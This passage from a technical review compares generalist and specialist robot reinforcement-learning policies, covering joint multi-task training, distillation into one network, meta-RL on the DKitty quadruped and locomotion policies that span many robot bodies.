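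To find out which change mattered most, they trained agents on nine humanoid tasks with every combination of the three changes. They then calculated each change's Shapley value, its average contribution across all possible orders of adding the three. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Specialists stopped benefiting from a larger critic at about 64 million parameters, while the generalist was still improving beyond 250 million.

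#### What the 40-fold saving means

On the 20 humanoid tasks, the generalist matched the score of the best specialists with about 40 times fewer gradient updates. Every agent trained for two million steps per task. Specialists made two updates after each step, while the generalist took one step on each of the 20 tasks before making its two updates.

| | One specialist | 20 specialists | Generalist, full run | Generalist, when it matches the specialists |
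|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience | 2 million | 40 million | 40 million | About 20 million |
| Gradient updates | 4 million | 80 million | 4 million | About 2 million |

Sharing updates among 20 tasks therefore accounts for a factor of 20, and learning from half as much experience accounts for the remaining factor of 2. The reduction in computation may be smaller than 40-fold, because the computation per update varies. Nauman and colleagues made the batches four times larger for multi-task training and used a larger critic than the earlier single-task agents had.

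The 20 specialists combined used as much data as the generalist, 40 million steps, so the comparison is even for an engineer who needs all 20 tasks. If the engineer needs only one task, the generalist has used 20 times as much data as the specialist. A specialist trained for 40 million steps on its own task might do better than the generalist, but the experiment did not include one. An optimal specialist can't lose to a generalist on its own task, so the result means that the specialists had not reached their optimum in the time allowed.

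There is also direct evidence that the other tasks helped. Nauman and colleagues trained generalists on three, six or nine humanoid tasks, with a million steps on each, and compared their scores on the three tasks they all shared. The scores rose with the number of tasks, especially for the largest networks, even though every agent had the same amount of practice on the shared tasks.

This benefit is less reliable when the robots have different bodies. Nauman and colleagues report that tasks with the same body usually help each other, while mixing bodies helped in some cases but not in others. Where it didn't help, the generalist still learned, but slightly more slowly.

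#### Transfer to new tasks

The generalists also served as starting points for learning new tasks. On 15 tasks from Meta-World and the humanoid benchmark, an agent that started with a generalist's weights learned faster on average than one that started from scratch, and faster than a new agent given the generalist's stored experience but not its weights. Larger generalists, and those trained on more tasks, were better starting points. Because these results are averages, some individual tasks may still have shown negative transfer.

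In a test with the robot hand, the researchers froze all the weights and changed only the embedding. For each of 29 new objects, they tried embeddings from the training objects and kept the one that worked best, using about 300 steps of experience. The policy thus adapted by selecting a behaviour it already had, and the hand succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a randomly chosen training embedding worked fairly well, so many of the objects probably need similar handling.

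#### Critic size and the number of tasks

McLean and colleagues compared generalists only with one another, but their results support the emphasis on the critic. They trained a policy network and a critic, each 1,024 units wide, on Meta-World's MT10 tasks, then repeated the training with one of the two narrowed to 400 or 200 units. Performance fell substantially when they narrowed the critic but changed little when they narrowed the policy network. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate returns for every task. The critic is used only during training, so making it larger doesn't increase the computation a robot needs to run the policy.

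Large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of lost plasticity, while networks of similar size trained on more tasks stayed adaptable. However, each task came with two million training steps, so training on 50 tasks took 100 million steps and training on ten took 20 million. The benefit may therefore come partly from the additional data, not only from the variety of tasks.

### Improving an existing robot model on many tasks

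Many generalist robot policies now begin as large models trained on demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* examines whether RL can improve such a model on many tasks at once. It starts from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of robot movements. A "specialist" in this study is π0.5 after further training with RL on one task, so it starts with everything the model learned earlier. Specialists and generalists receive the same kind of instruction, so neither has an advantage in knowing which task to do.

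The main experiments use MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated homes in which a robot arm must grasp and lift household objects. A task is one object in one scene. The researchers trained on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, and the largest set has 12 objects with 12 scenes each. They chose the tasks so that π0.5 began with a success rate of about 30% on every set. Training ran for ten rounds with 20 attempts per task in each, so the policy made 200 attempts at a task whether it trained on that task alone or together with 143 others.

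They compared three ways of learning from these attempts.

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to copy its own successful attempts, without a critic.
- Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. The model proposes 32 sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one that a newly trained critic rates highest.
- Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) also trains a critic, but uses it to update the model so that it proposes highly rated movements more often.

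OGPO, Best-of-N and filtered fine-tuning all raised success on the training tasks. Multi-task success rates were 43 to 50 percentage points higher with OGPO than with filtered fine-tuning, and 15 to 21 points higher with Best-of-N. On average, the specialists had a slightly higher success rate than the generalists.

The comparison behind this small lead is only approximate. The specialists' average comes from four tasks, two with boxes and two with spatulas, while the larger task sets include many other objects. Only the four-task generalist was trained and tested on the same tasks as the specialists. The sets were chosen to have the same initial success rate, but some objects may still be harder to master.

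Joint training saved computation: with the same amount of data, 16 separate Best-of-N runs needed 2.9 times as many gradient steps as one run on all 16 tasks to reach similar performance. BRC saved much more, but the two figures are not directly comparable because BRC trains an entire agent from scratch, while Best-of-N trains only a critic for a model that already succeeds about a third of the time.

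#### Scenes and objects outside the training set

The advantage of training on many tasks was much clearer with new scenes and objects. After RL on a single task, the models did worse than the original π0.5 on new objects, and improved modestly at best on new scenes with the same object. With more training tasks, the critic-based methods gained up to 58 percentage points over π0.5 on new scenes and up to 39 points on new objects.

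Filtered fine-tuning also improved success on new scenes, but after training on 64 tasks, its success on new objects was 10.6 points below that of π0.5. Updating only the part of the model that produces movements reduced this gap to 2.2 points, but also removed most of the improvement elsewhere.

The variety of the training tasks mattered as well as their number. The researchers compared training on eight scenes with one object against training on eight objects with one scene each. With Best-of-N, training on varied scenes gave 6.6 points more success on new scenes, and training on varied objects gave 9.4 points more on new objects. With OGPO, only training on varied objects raised success above the original model's on both new scenes and new objects.

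Transfer also depended on how similar the objects were. A critic trained on spatulas was more useful for knives than one trained on boxes, presumably because a robot grasps spatulas and knives similarly. Wine bottles had no close match among the first objects in training. After training on 144 tasks, Best-of-N lifted them 44% of the time and OGPO 12%, well below the original model. OGPO, which updates the model, can therefore damage a skill that Best-of-N preserves by choosing among the model's existing proposals.

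This generalisation was more limited on LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark whose tasks differ more in layout, movements and goals. The researchers tested filtered fine-tuning and Best-of-N on up to 64 of its tasks. The specialists' lead on the training tasks seemed larger than on MolmoSpaces, and Best-of-N trained on 64 tasks barely improved on the original model. Neither method improved success on new tasks. Filtered fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while Best-of-N caused very little.

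BRC's normalized residual critic worked well here too, raising success by more than 10 points over a plain network. But unlike in BRC, predicting a single value worked better than predicting a distribution over returns. The researchers suspect this is because returns are distributed very differently from task to task. Predicting a distribution may have worked better in BRC because that method rescales each task's rewards before sorting returns into bins, but neither study tests this explanation.

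### Distilling specialists into one policy

Instead of training a generalist by RL, engineers can train the specialists first and then distil them into one network, which takes three steps. An RL run produces a specialist for each task, the specialists perform their tasks while a program records what the generalist would observe and which actions the specialists take, and a single network learns to predict those actions. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the recordings for task $i$, one common loss is

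$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

where $o$ is the generalist's observation and $a$ is the specialist's action. Rewards do not appear in this loss, so a task with large rewards can't dominate it, and there is no critic whose targets keep moving. Nauman and colleagues note that practical systems often rely on distillation because joint RL is so brittle. Reset & Distill applies it to tasks that arrive in sequence.

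Distillation still requires training the specialists, and the generalist can end up less skilled than they are because small copying errors can take it into states missing from their recordings.

A generalist can also fall short because it receives less information than the specialist. Suppose two equally common cans look identical, but the heavy one needs a grip of 10 newtons and the light one needs 4. A specialist that receives the weight as an input applies the correct force each time. A generalist that receives only the can's appearance, and is trained to minimise squared error, will apply the average of 7 newtons and drop the heavy can. Fixing this would require another source of information, such as a sensor that detects slipping, rather than more recordings.

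#### A 26-point gap in dexterous grasping

Both problems could arise in *UniDex-ViTac*. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to grasp ten everyday objects, lift them at least 20 centimetres and hold them for three seconds. Each specialist learned to grasp, lift and hold one object with PPO, starting from movements in videos of people. The specialists had information that a real robot would not have, including the object's exact position, mass and friction, and they also had a human reference movement to follow.

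The generalist learned from 1,000 successful recordings per object. The researchers accepted a recording only if the specialist succeeded in five further attempts with varied starting conditions. The generalist observes a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, the positions of the robot's joints and fingertips, and one contact signal per finger. It does not receive the object's identity or true position, or a human movement to follow.

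The specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time and the generalist 68.3%, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap was only 3.6 points for a bottle of bleach cleanser but 46.8 for a mug, which the specialist lifted in 94.8% of attempts and the generalist in 48%.

The privileged information probably explains part of this gap, but other results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Lee and colleagues also used RL to train one policy on all ten objects, with the same kinds of observations as the specialists. Each specialist made 1,000 updates, and the joint policy made 10,000. Every run used 8,192 simulated environments at a time, which the joint policy divided among the objects, so total training was about equal. The joint policy reached only 56.0%, 38 points below the specialists.

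That figure comes from the end of training, while the others come from separate final tests, so the exact differences are uncertain. The joint policy also used an ordinary network the same size as each specialist's. Nauman and colleagues' results suggest that a larger, normalized critic might have helped, but Lee and colleagues did not try one.

They also gave a distilled generalist the object's identity and exact position in place of the point cloud. It succeeded only 53.4% of the time, or 58.4% with the contact signals. These generalists still lacked some of the specialists' information, such as mass and friction, and had a different training schedule. But their results make it unlikely that knowing the object and its position alone would close the gap.

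The specialists could not run on the real robot in this form because they depend on information available only in simulation. The distilled generalist could run on it and succeeded in 73 of 110 physical trials without training on real demonstrations. Its success rate was 70% on six training objects and 62% on five new ones. For an engineer who needs a working robot, the specialists' 94.3% therefore mainly indicates what better information could make possible.

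#### Parity with specialists in π0.7

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better outcome on real robots. It compares a generalist, a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters, to specialists based on an earlier model, π0.6. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed both models and trained the specialists with demonstrations, human corrections and the robots' own practice. These specialists, called π*0.6, make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry.

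π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists on all of these tasks without further training on any of them. It also completed more boxes and more loads of varied laundry per hour than they did. On other tasks, including peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it performed nearly as well as specialists that had learned from demonstrations.

However, the generalist, π0.7, was trained partly on attempts recorded while the π*0.6 specialists were learning by RL, which Ai and colleagues describe as a kind of distillation. The result shows that one network can hold the skills of several specialists, but not that engineers could have skipped training the specialists. The comparison also doesn't control for data or computation, and π0.7 has a newer design that includes a memory of recent camera images.

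Ordinary distillation copies good and bad attempts alike unless someone filters the recordings. Ai and colleagues instead kept the bad attempts and labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model learned to predict actions from these labels as well as from the images and instructions. At test time, they set the quality to 5, specified no mistakes and requested a short attempt, at the 15th percentile of recorded lengths for that task.

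These labels could explain how a generalist works faster than the specialists it learned from. If a specialist takes between one and two minutes to fold a shirt, a network that copies all its attempts will tend to reproduce a typical speed. If each attempt is labeled with its duration, the network can learn what distinguishes the fast ones and act that way every time. Removing the labels lowered performance on all the tasks from the π*0.6 comparison, and successes per hour fell the most.

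Removing the data from autonomous attempts also made the model worse. But that data included attempts by other earlier models as well as the RL specialists, so the result doesn't show how much the specialists alone contributed.

In its announcement *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence says the model performs a wide range of dexterous tasks as well as fine-tuned specialists do. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe comparable performance "on selected tasks", which is closer to what the experiments support. They still see a reason to train specialists, because a small policy can respond faster and run on cheaper hardware.

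Their own method works in the opposite direction from distillation into a generalist. A compact policy first copies successful demonstrations, which can come from a generalist, and then improves through RL on one task. A large network estimates progress and the risk of failure during training, but afterwards the robot runs only the compact policy. In their experiments, this policy has three layers of 512 units on top of a small image-processing network.

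Speed can be a constraint for a large generalist. In the MolmoSpaces experiments, π0.5 took 146 milliseconds to propose one sequence of movements on a data-centre processor. Proposing 32 sequences and choosing the best took 511 milliseconds. With eight proposals, it took 233 milliseconds and succeeded only slightly less often.

### The comparisons together

The table lists the main comparisons. The experience column shows whether the generalist had as much practice on each task as the corresponding specialist.

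| Study and generalist | What the generalist received about the task | Experience | Gradient updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauman and colleagues, joint RL | A learned embedding for each task | Same per task | 40 times fewer to match 20 humanoid specialists | Generalist equal or ahead |
| *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, MolmoSpaces | A written instruction, as for the specialists | Same per task | 2.9 times fewer for 16 tasks with Best-of-N | Specialists slightly ahead on training tasks |
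| Lee and colleagues, joint RL | The same kinds of privileged observations as the specialists | About the same per object | Same total | Specialists ahead by about 38 points |
| Lee and colleagues, distillation | Camera points, joint positions and contact, but no object identity | 1,000 specialist recordings per object | Not comparable, since the generalist learned by copying | Specialists ahead by 26 points |
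| Ai and colleagues, training that included specialist data | A written instruction and labels for speed and quality, sometimes with images of the next goal | Not matched | Not matched | About equal, with the generalist faster on boxes and varied laundry |

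## A quadruped experiment that reported parity with single-task training

In July 2021, Kuzhamuratov and colleagues also reported that, in an earlier and much smaller experiment, their meta-trained quadruped robot performed about as well as one trained on a single task. They tested PEARL, which infers a task variable from experience, and MAML, which updates the policy's weights. This claim holds for one of their four sets of tasks, if the first few attempts are excluded.

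### The robot and what it observes

The robot, DKitty, has four identical legs with three motorised joints each. Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) published the design in *ROBEL* as a cheap platform for RL research. It cost about $4,200 and took about six hours to assemble.

The policy chooses a target angle for each of the 12 joints ten times a second. It observes the position, orientation and velocity of the torso, the angles and speeds of the joints, how upright the robot is, and its previous action. The previous action matters because a joint may still be moving towards its last target when the next command arrives.

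In each episode, the robot has 160 steps, or 16 seconds, to reach a target 2 metres away. It succeeds if it gets within half a metre of the target while its torso points within about 26 degrees of the starting direction. It therefore has to walk backward to reach a target behind it. The reward rises as the robot gets closer, and every step spent near the target and facing the right way earns 15 extra points.

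The policy does not observe where the target is. In ROBEL's standard walking task, the observation includes the offset from the robot to the target, which reveals the target's direction. Kuzhamuratov and colleagues leave it out of their list of observations, so the robot has to work out the direction from its rewards. This is a good test of adaptation but an artificial one, because anyone who can calculate the reward already knows where the target is and could tell the policy.

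### Four sets of tasks

| Task set | Variants in training | Variants on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Target ahead or behind | Both |
| Friction | Coefficients of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 | A smooth table (about 0.5) and a carpet (about 1.0) |
| Slope | −15 to 15 degrees, in steps of 5 | −10, 0 and 10 degrees |
| Inverted joint | The middle joint of one leg reversed, or none | All five, plus some pairs of reversed joints |

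A reversed joint moves opposite to the policy's command, so no single memoryless policy suits every variant, just as none suits both walking forward and walking backward.

Kuzhamuratov and colleagues did all the training in simulation. They present meta-learning as an alternative to domain randomization, but they randomized the robot's mass, motor strength and joint damping while training the meta-learning agents. They therefore used PEARL's task inference together with domain randomization.

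### Results in simulation

PEARL used three uncounted episodes (48 seconds of walking) to identify the task. MAML used 20 (a little over five minutes), then updated its weights once.

| Task set | Success, PEARL | Success, MAML | Return, PEARL | Return, MAML | Final distance from target, PEARL | Final distance from target, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 100% | 45% | 2,110 | 441 | 0.18 m | 0.82 m |
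| Friction | 100% | 98% | 2,058 | 967 | 0.11 m | 0.23 m |
| Slope | 100% | 25% | 1,912 | 229 | 0.15 m | 0.71 m |
| Inverted joint | 98% | 88% | 1,950 | 749 | 0.13 m | 0.26 m |

MAML's success rate on direction was 45%, but its average final distance from the target was 0.82 metres, which suggests that the robot usually moved in the right direction and often stopped short. A robot that always walked the same way would have a similar success rate, 50%, but would end up 4 metres from the target whenever the target was in the other direction, so its average final distance would be about 2 metres.

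In the friction results, the two methods succeeded almost equally often, but MAML earned less than half the return, a large difference that the success rate does not reflect. The robot collects most of its reward near the target, so it probably took longer to get there with MAML.

The test tasks came from the same short lists as the training tasks, so PEARL only had to identify which of two to seven familiar variants it had been given.

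### Results on the real robot

For each task, the researchers ran ten tests of ten episodes. PEARL needed about four episodes to identify the direction or the reversed joint, and from the fourth onwards it routinely reached the target. The quadruped walked about as well with a reversed joint in a hind leg as with no fault, but worse with one in a front leg.

The direction test compared PEARL in its fourth to tenth episodes with a SAC policy trained to walk in only one direction. PEARL approached the target at least as well as the SAC policy.

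On the table and the carpet, PEARL performed about the same as a single SAC policy trained with randomized friction. On the slopes, it did better than the other methods. The robot got stuck about halfway up the 10-degree slope with SAC, and it failed both uphill and downhill with truncated quantile critics (TQC), a related algorithm. With PEARL, it climbed by pushing with its hind legs and keeping its front legs close together for support.

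MAML failed the direction test on the real robot. Its initial policy behaved very differently there than in simulation, so the episodes it collected were a poor basis for updating the weights. Kuzhamuratov and colleagues blame MAML's on-policy inner loop, which they believe benefits less from domain randomization than SAC does. That may be right, but the move to hardware wasn't the only problem, since MAML had already failed more than half the time in simulation.

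The researchers also tested faults that were absent from training by reversing the middle joints of two legs at once, for each of the six possible pairs. In simulation, PEARL coped with every pair except the two front legs. The real robot coped with three pairs and fell over almost immediately with the others. This test is the study's clearest evidence of adaptation to something new, but it also shows how much of that ability can be lost on hardware.

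### What the plots of the task variable show

PEARL's task variable has five numbers in this experiment. To plot it, Kuzhamuratov and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept the first two directions. Each point is the estimate of the task in one episode.

At the start of a test, the points for different tasks overlap because PEARL's first guesses are almost random. The points then move apart, and by the fourth episode they usually form a separate group for each task. The plots are good evidence that the encoder, which had trained only on simulated data, could use a real robot's movements to tell tasks apart.

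They are weaker evidence that telling the tasks apart was useful. On the friction tasks, a SAC policy with no task variable did about as well. The tightness of the groups doesn't mean much either, because PEARL's estimate narrows with every transition, whether or not it is right.

In the videos, almost any value of PEARL's task variable makes the robot walk purposefully forward or backward, and only a small range makes it move chaotically around its starting point. The robot may set off in the wrong direction and correct itself after three or four episodes. Adaptation in this task amounts to choosing between two behaviours PEARL has already learned.

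### How far the claim of parity holds

#### Four agents

The researchers trained a separate meta-learning agent for each of four sets of tasks, although the abstract describes a robot that can solve "a wide range of locomotion tasks". The agent that could walk in both directions had not practised on slopes, and the one that could handle slopes had not practised with a reversed joint. To choose the right agent, an engineer would have to know what kind of change the robot was facing, which is part of what a meta-RL agent is supposed to infer.

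A single agent trained on every combination of the training variants would have 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210 tasks instead of at most seven. PEARL might have worked with that many tasks, but the experiment did not test this.

#### The uncounted episodes

PEARL matched the direction specialist only after three episodes of practice. If it walked the right way half the time in those three episodes and every time in the next seven, it would average 8.5 successes in ten episodes, compared with 9.5 for the adapting policy in the earlier example and ten for a perfect specialist.

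Leaving out the early episodes is normal in meta-RL, and Rakelly and colleagues did so when they introduced PEARL. This is reasonable if the robot will walk in the same direction for an hour, but if the direction changes every minute, the 48 seconds of practice take up most of that time.

#### The missing specialists

Only the direction test included a specialist trained on a single task. The "single-task" policies for friction and slope had trained on randomized versions of the whole task set, so they were generalists too. A specialist could have been trained on the carpet or the 10-degree slope alone. The reversed-joint test had no single-task comparison.

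*RMA* (2021), another quadruped study from the same month, suggests that a domain-randomized policy is a fairly weak baseline. In its simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded 62.4% of the time, while one that also received information about conditions such as friction and payload succeeded 76.2% of the time. The paper describes the first policy as very conservative. PEARL could therefore have matched a domain-randomized policy and still performed much worse than a specialist.

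Angarola, Affonso and Becker (2025), in *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments*, made the kind of comparison that the 2021 study lacks. For a simulated quadruped, they trained one generalist policy on all five terrains and one specialist policy on each, then measured how often each policy followed commands to move and turn at given speeds. On ordinary flat ground, the generalist followed 93.1% of the commands and the specialist 94.7%. On a slippery floor, the generalist followed 47.1% and the specialist 77.9%. The specialists had an advantage in training because each used the same settings as the generalist but practised on only one terrain.

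Kuzhamuratov and colleagues' results also show that whether a generalist appears to match a specialist can depend on which surfaces are tested. They tested the real robot on a table with a friction coefficient of about 0.5 and a carpet with a coefficient of about 1.0. They tested a much more slippery floor, with a coefficient of 0.2, only in simulation, although a specialist might have had the most to gain there.

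The slope results are hard to interpret for a different reason. SAC had trained on randomized slopes, yet it could not climb one of 10 degrees. It may have learned a compromise too weak for climbing, or the simulator may have represented the slope poorly. A SAC policy trained only on the 10-degree slope would have helped to separate these explanations. PEARL succeeded where two other policies failed, but without that comparison we can't tell whether it matched a good specialist.

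#### Few tests and unknown training budgets

Ten tests per task are enough to reveal a complete failure, such as SAC's on the slope, but not a modest difference. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten independent trials give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100% for the true success rate. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences of less than ten percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy.

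Kuzhamuratov and colleagues had more data than ten trials would provide, because they counted seven episodes of each test. If all 70 episodes had been independent and successful, the lower end of the interval would be about 95%. But the episodes within a test share the same accumulated experience, so one wrong inference can spoil several of them, and the effective number of trials is between 10 and 70. The researchers also compared distances to the target, which can reveal smaller differences than success rates.

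More tests of the same policy would not show how much the results vary between training runs. The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each agent or for how many steps, so readers can't tell whether PEARL and the specialists had the same amount of training per task. PEARL's policy and critic networks were also slightly wider, with 300 units per layer compared with SAC's 256.

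### The statement about transferred policies

The abstract also states that "a transferred policy is usually inferior to that trained from scratch", but the paper and its appendices contain no measurement of this. No experiment involved training a policy on one task and then fine-tuning it on another, and the researchers did not report running the forward specialist on the backward task.

They could have tested the statement with little extra work by fine-tuning a forward-walking SAC policy to walk backward and comparing it with one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The statement is only background to the experiment, and other researchers' results on fine-tuning are mixed. PEARL's results don't depend on it, since a robot that can switch direction without retraining is useful even if fine-tuning works well.

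### What the experiment establishes

The direction test is the strongest part of the study. A single policy, trained only in simulation and never told which way to go, learned whether to walk forward or backward from about three episodes of rewards on a real robot. It then walked about as well as a policy trained for that direction alone. The tests with reversed joints show that the same method can also identify a fault and compensate for it, but without a specialist policy for comparison, the loss in performance is unknown.

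Kuzhamuratov and colleagues believed they were the first to show that meta-learning could serve as an alternative to domain randomization on a real robot. At least two studies from 2019, neither of which they cite, had already compared the two approaches on hardware.

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, Arndt, Hazara and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to hit hockey pucks to a target despite unknown friction. The domain-randomized policy initially performed better than the meta-trained one, but further training on the real robot sometimes made it worse. The meta-trained policy improved or levelled off. In simulation, they also trained a separate policy for each friction condition to estimate the best achievable performance, a comparison missing from the 2021 friction and slope tests.

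The other study, *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization* (2019), used a four-legged robot, Minitaur. Its policy takes a two-number task variable as input, and the robot tries different values to search for the best one. After 15 episodes of at most five seconds each, Minitaur could climb a slope of about 10 degrees, even though it had trained only on flat ground. The domain-randomized policy fell backward. DKitty's agent had practised on 10-degree slopes throughout its training.

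## Legged robots across many bodies, faults and terrains

Each DKitty agent had to recognise which of at most seven conditions it faced, all of them seen in training. Outside a laboratory, a motor may weaken, someone may add a load, or engineers may want to use the same controller on a different robot. Later studies of legged robots cover a much wider range of such changes, and a few also include specialist policies trained for comparison.

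### Early methods for adapting to damage and load

In 2018, Nagabandi and colleagues used the idea behind MAML to meta-train a model of a small six-legged robot's dynamics instead of a policy. The model predicts how each command will move the robot, and the method keeps updating the model's weights from the last few movements. A planner then uses the updated model to search for commands that should keep the robot on its path. The robot could adjust to a missing leg, a slope or a load. Updating the model requires no rewards and can use every step, so it avoids the large batches of episodes that MAML needs to estimate a policy gradient.

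In 2020, Song and colleagues used evolutionary meta-learning to adapt the policy itself. Because MAML's gradient estimates are noisy, they replaced its inner gradient step with a search. The robot tries several random changes to its policy, keeps the best and repeats. A real quadruped adapted to changed dynamics with less than three minutes of data.

RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation), from 2021, adapts to new conditions in a fraction of a second. The policy is first trained in simulation, where it receives a compressed description of the true conditions, such as friction and payload, as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent states and actions. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate instead, and no weights change.

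Like PEARL and VariBAD, RMA gives its policy an inferred task variable. But the simulator supplies the variable's correct value during training, so the estimator can learn by ordinary supervised learning, without an outer loop that rewards good adaptation. This makes training simpler, but the policy trains as if it already knew the conditions, so it never learns to move in order to gather information. That matters little for walking, since every step on a slippery floor provides information about friction, but it would matter much more if the robot had to search for a target.

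### A meta-policy for choosing leg lengths

An engineer choosing leg lengths for a quadruped has to compare many designs, and the comparison is fair only if each design walks as well as it can. A policy that controls short legs better than long ones would make short legs look better. Training a separate policy for each design would solve this, but it is impractical when a search may involve a thousand designs.

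Belmonte-Baeza, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Design of Legged Robots*, used MAML to train one policy for quadruped designs with different leg dimensions. They started from the ANYmal C, with thighs and shanks of 350 millimetres. Each design scales the thighs and shanks by separate factors between 0.6 and 1.4, so either part can be 210 to 490 millimetres long, and the part's mass changes in proportion. The simulated robot has to follow random speed and turning commands on rough ground. Each meta-training update uses five randomly drawn designs.

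The policy receives the leg lengths as inputs, along with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact height of the ground around each foot, so it doesn't have to identify the task. MAML is meant to find weights that, after a little fine-tuning, work nearly as well for any design as a policy trained for that design alone.

The researchers compared this meta-policy with a naive policy trained on randomly drawn designs without the inner loop. The meta-policy earned a higher average reward on every design they tested. After adaptation, its rewards were comparable to those of specialists they trained for particular designs. The paper describes the meta-policy as "close-to-optimal" but plots the rewards without stating the differences, so it is hard to express how close as a percentage.

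It is also unclear how much of the advantage over the naive policy comes from meta-training. During the design search, the meta-policy received five PPO updates for each design, each using 50 steps from each of 300 simulated robots. The total of 75,000 steps is 15 times what Meta-World allows for adaptation. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do not mention giving the naive policy the same updates. Mandi and colleagues' results suggest that with them it might have matched the meta-policy, since ordinary multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning was hard to beat in their experiments.

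The saving in computation is clearer. The meta-policy took about 72 hours to train and each specialist about 12, so the meta-policy saves time when there are more than six designs to evaluate. The search covered 1,050 designs, in 30 generations of 35. Training a specialist for each, one after another, would have taken 12,600 hours, or almost a year and a half. With the trained meta-policy, the search took 1.4 hours.

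On flat ground, the search for low joint torque shortened the legs to a little over 60% of their original length and improved the torque score by 43.5%. On the steepest hills, the design that followed commands best had legs about 20% longer than the original's and scored 28% better. If the meta-policy controls extreme designs less well than moderate ones, these results are slightly biased towards moderate designs. The researchers did not build any of these designs.

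### One policy for different robots

The robots in the design study differed only in their legs, but in *MetaLoco*, Zargarbashi, Di Giuro and colleagues (2024) wanted a policy that could control any ordinary quadruped without being given its measurements. They used a version of RL² to train a recurrent policy on a small set of randomly generated quadrupeds.

Unlike the original RL², their policy does not receive rewards as inputs. The training reward measures how closely the robot follows a reference motion calculated for its particular body. Computing this reward on a real robot would require the same measurements that the policy is meant to work without. The policy doesn't need rewards as inputs because only the body is hidden, and the desired speed and gait come from a joystick. It could not have solved DKitty's direction task, where the rewards were the only information about which way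 to walk.

The universal policy worked on three real Unitree robots that were absent from training, the Go1, Go2 and Aliengo. A policy trained only for the Go1 failed on simulated quadrupeds that the universal policy could control, which is good evidence that a specialist transfers badly to other bodies. But someone with a single robot would need to know how the universal policy compares with a specialist trained for that robot.

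#### Sixteen robots with different numbers of joints

In *One Policy to Run Them All*, Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with a much more varied set of robots. They trained one policy on nine quadrupeds, five humanoids, a two-legged robot and a six-legged robot. The robots range from 0.2 kilograms with eight joints to 93 kilograms with 24 joints.

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it can't directly control both. Their architecture, URMA, applies the same small networks to every joint. Let $o_j$ be the current readings from joint $j$ and $d_j$ a description of the joint, including its position, axis and maximum torque. URMA calculates

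$$z = \sum_j \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(d_j)}{\tau}\right) \odot g(o_j)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small networks, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how concentrated the softmax weights are. The description thus determines which entries of the summary $z$ receive the joint's readings. Another network turns the summary and the robot's general readings into a plan for the whole body, and a decoder combines this plan with each joint's description to produce the command for that joint. An extra joint adds a term to the sum but no new weights.

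This is multi-task RL, because the descriptions identify the robot that the policy controls. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions given to a trained policy, Unitree's A1 quadruped fell after one or two steps, and its H1 humanoid usually fell immediately.

The generalist trained for 100 million steps on each of the 16 robots, or 1.6 billion in total. Specialists trained for 100 million steps on one robot learned much more slowly. The researchers also trained specialists for 1.6 billion steps on their own robots, a control the BRC experiments lacked. With this much training, the A1 specialist eventually caught up with a generalist that had never trained on the A1. On this robot, the generalist's advantage was therefore that it needed less experience per robot, not that it could outperform a specialist.

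Training one policy on different types of robot caused little interference. Quadrupeds did as well as they did when the policy trained on their type alone, and bipeds and humanoids did marginally worse.

The policy performed better on new robots that more closely resembled the ones it had trained on. It controlled the A1 well after training on the similar Go1 and Go2, among others, but had more trouble with the Silver Badger, a quadruped with an additional joint in its spine. When the researchers left the H1 or another humanoid, Talos, out of training, the policy could not control the missing robot at all. Fine-tuning the policy for 20 million steps still gave better results on both humanoids than training from scratch for the same number of steps. Bohlinger and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear with longer training.

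#### A thousand generated bodies

Five humanoids may have been too few for the policy to learn what humanoids have in common. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated 1,012 robots, about a third each humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods. They varied limb size, knee joint range and the number of knees per leg, from zero to three. They trained a specialist policy for each training robot with PPO, then distilled the specialists into one policy with a larger version of URMA. Training the specialists took five days on 160 GPUs and more than two trillion simulated steps.

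The researchers held out a fifth of the bodies for testing and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest. The average reward on unseen bodies rose from 18 to almost 30 as the number of training bodies increased. Quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving at around 100 training bodies of their own type, but humanoids kept improving up to the full set of 278. Recording more data from only 5% of the bodies soon stopped helping, so variety mattered more than the amount of data.

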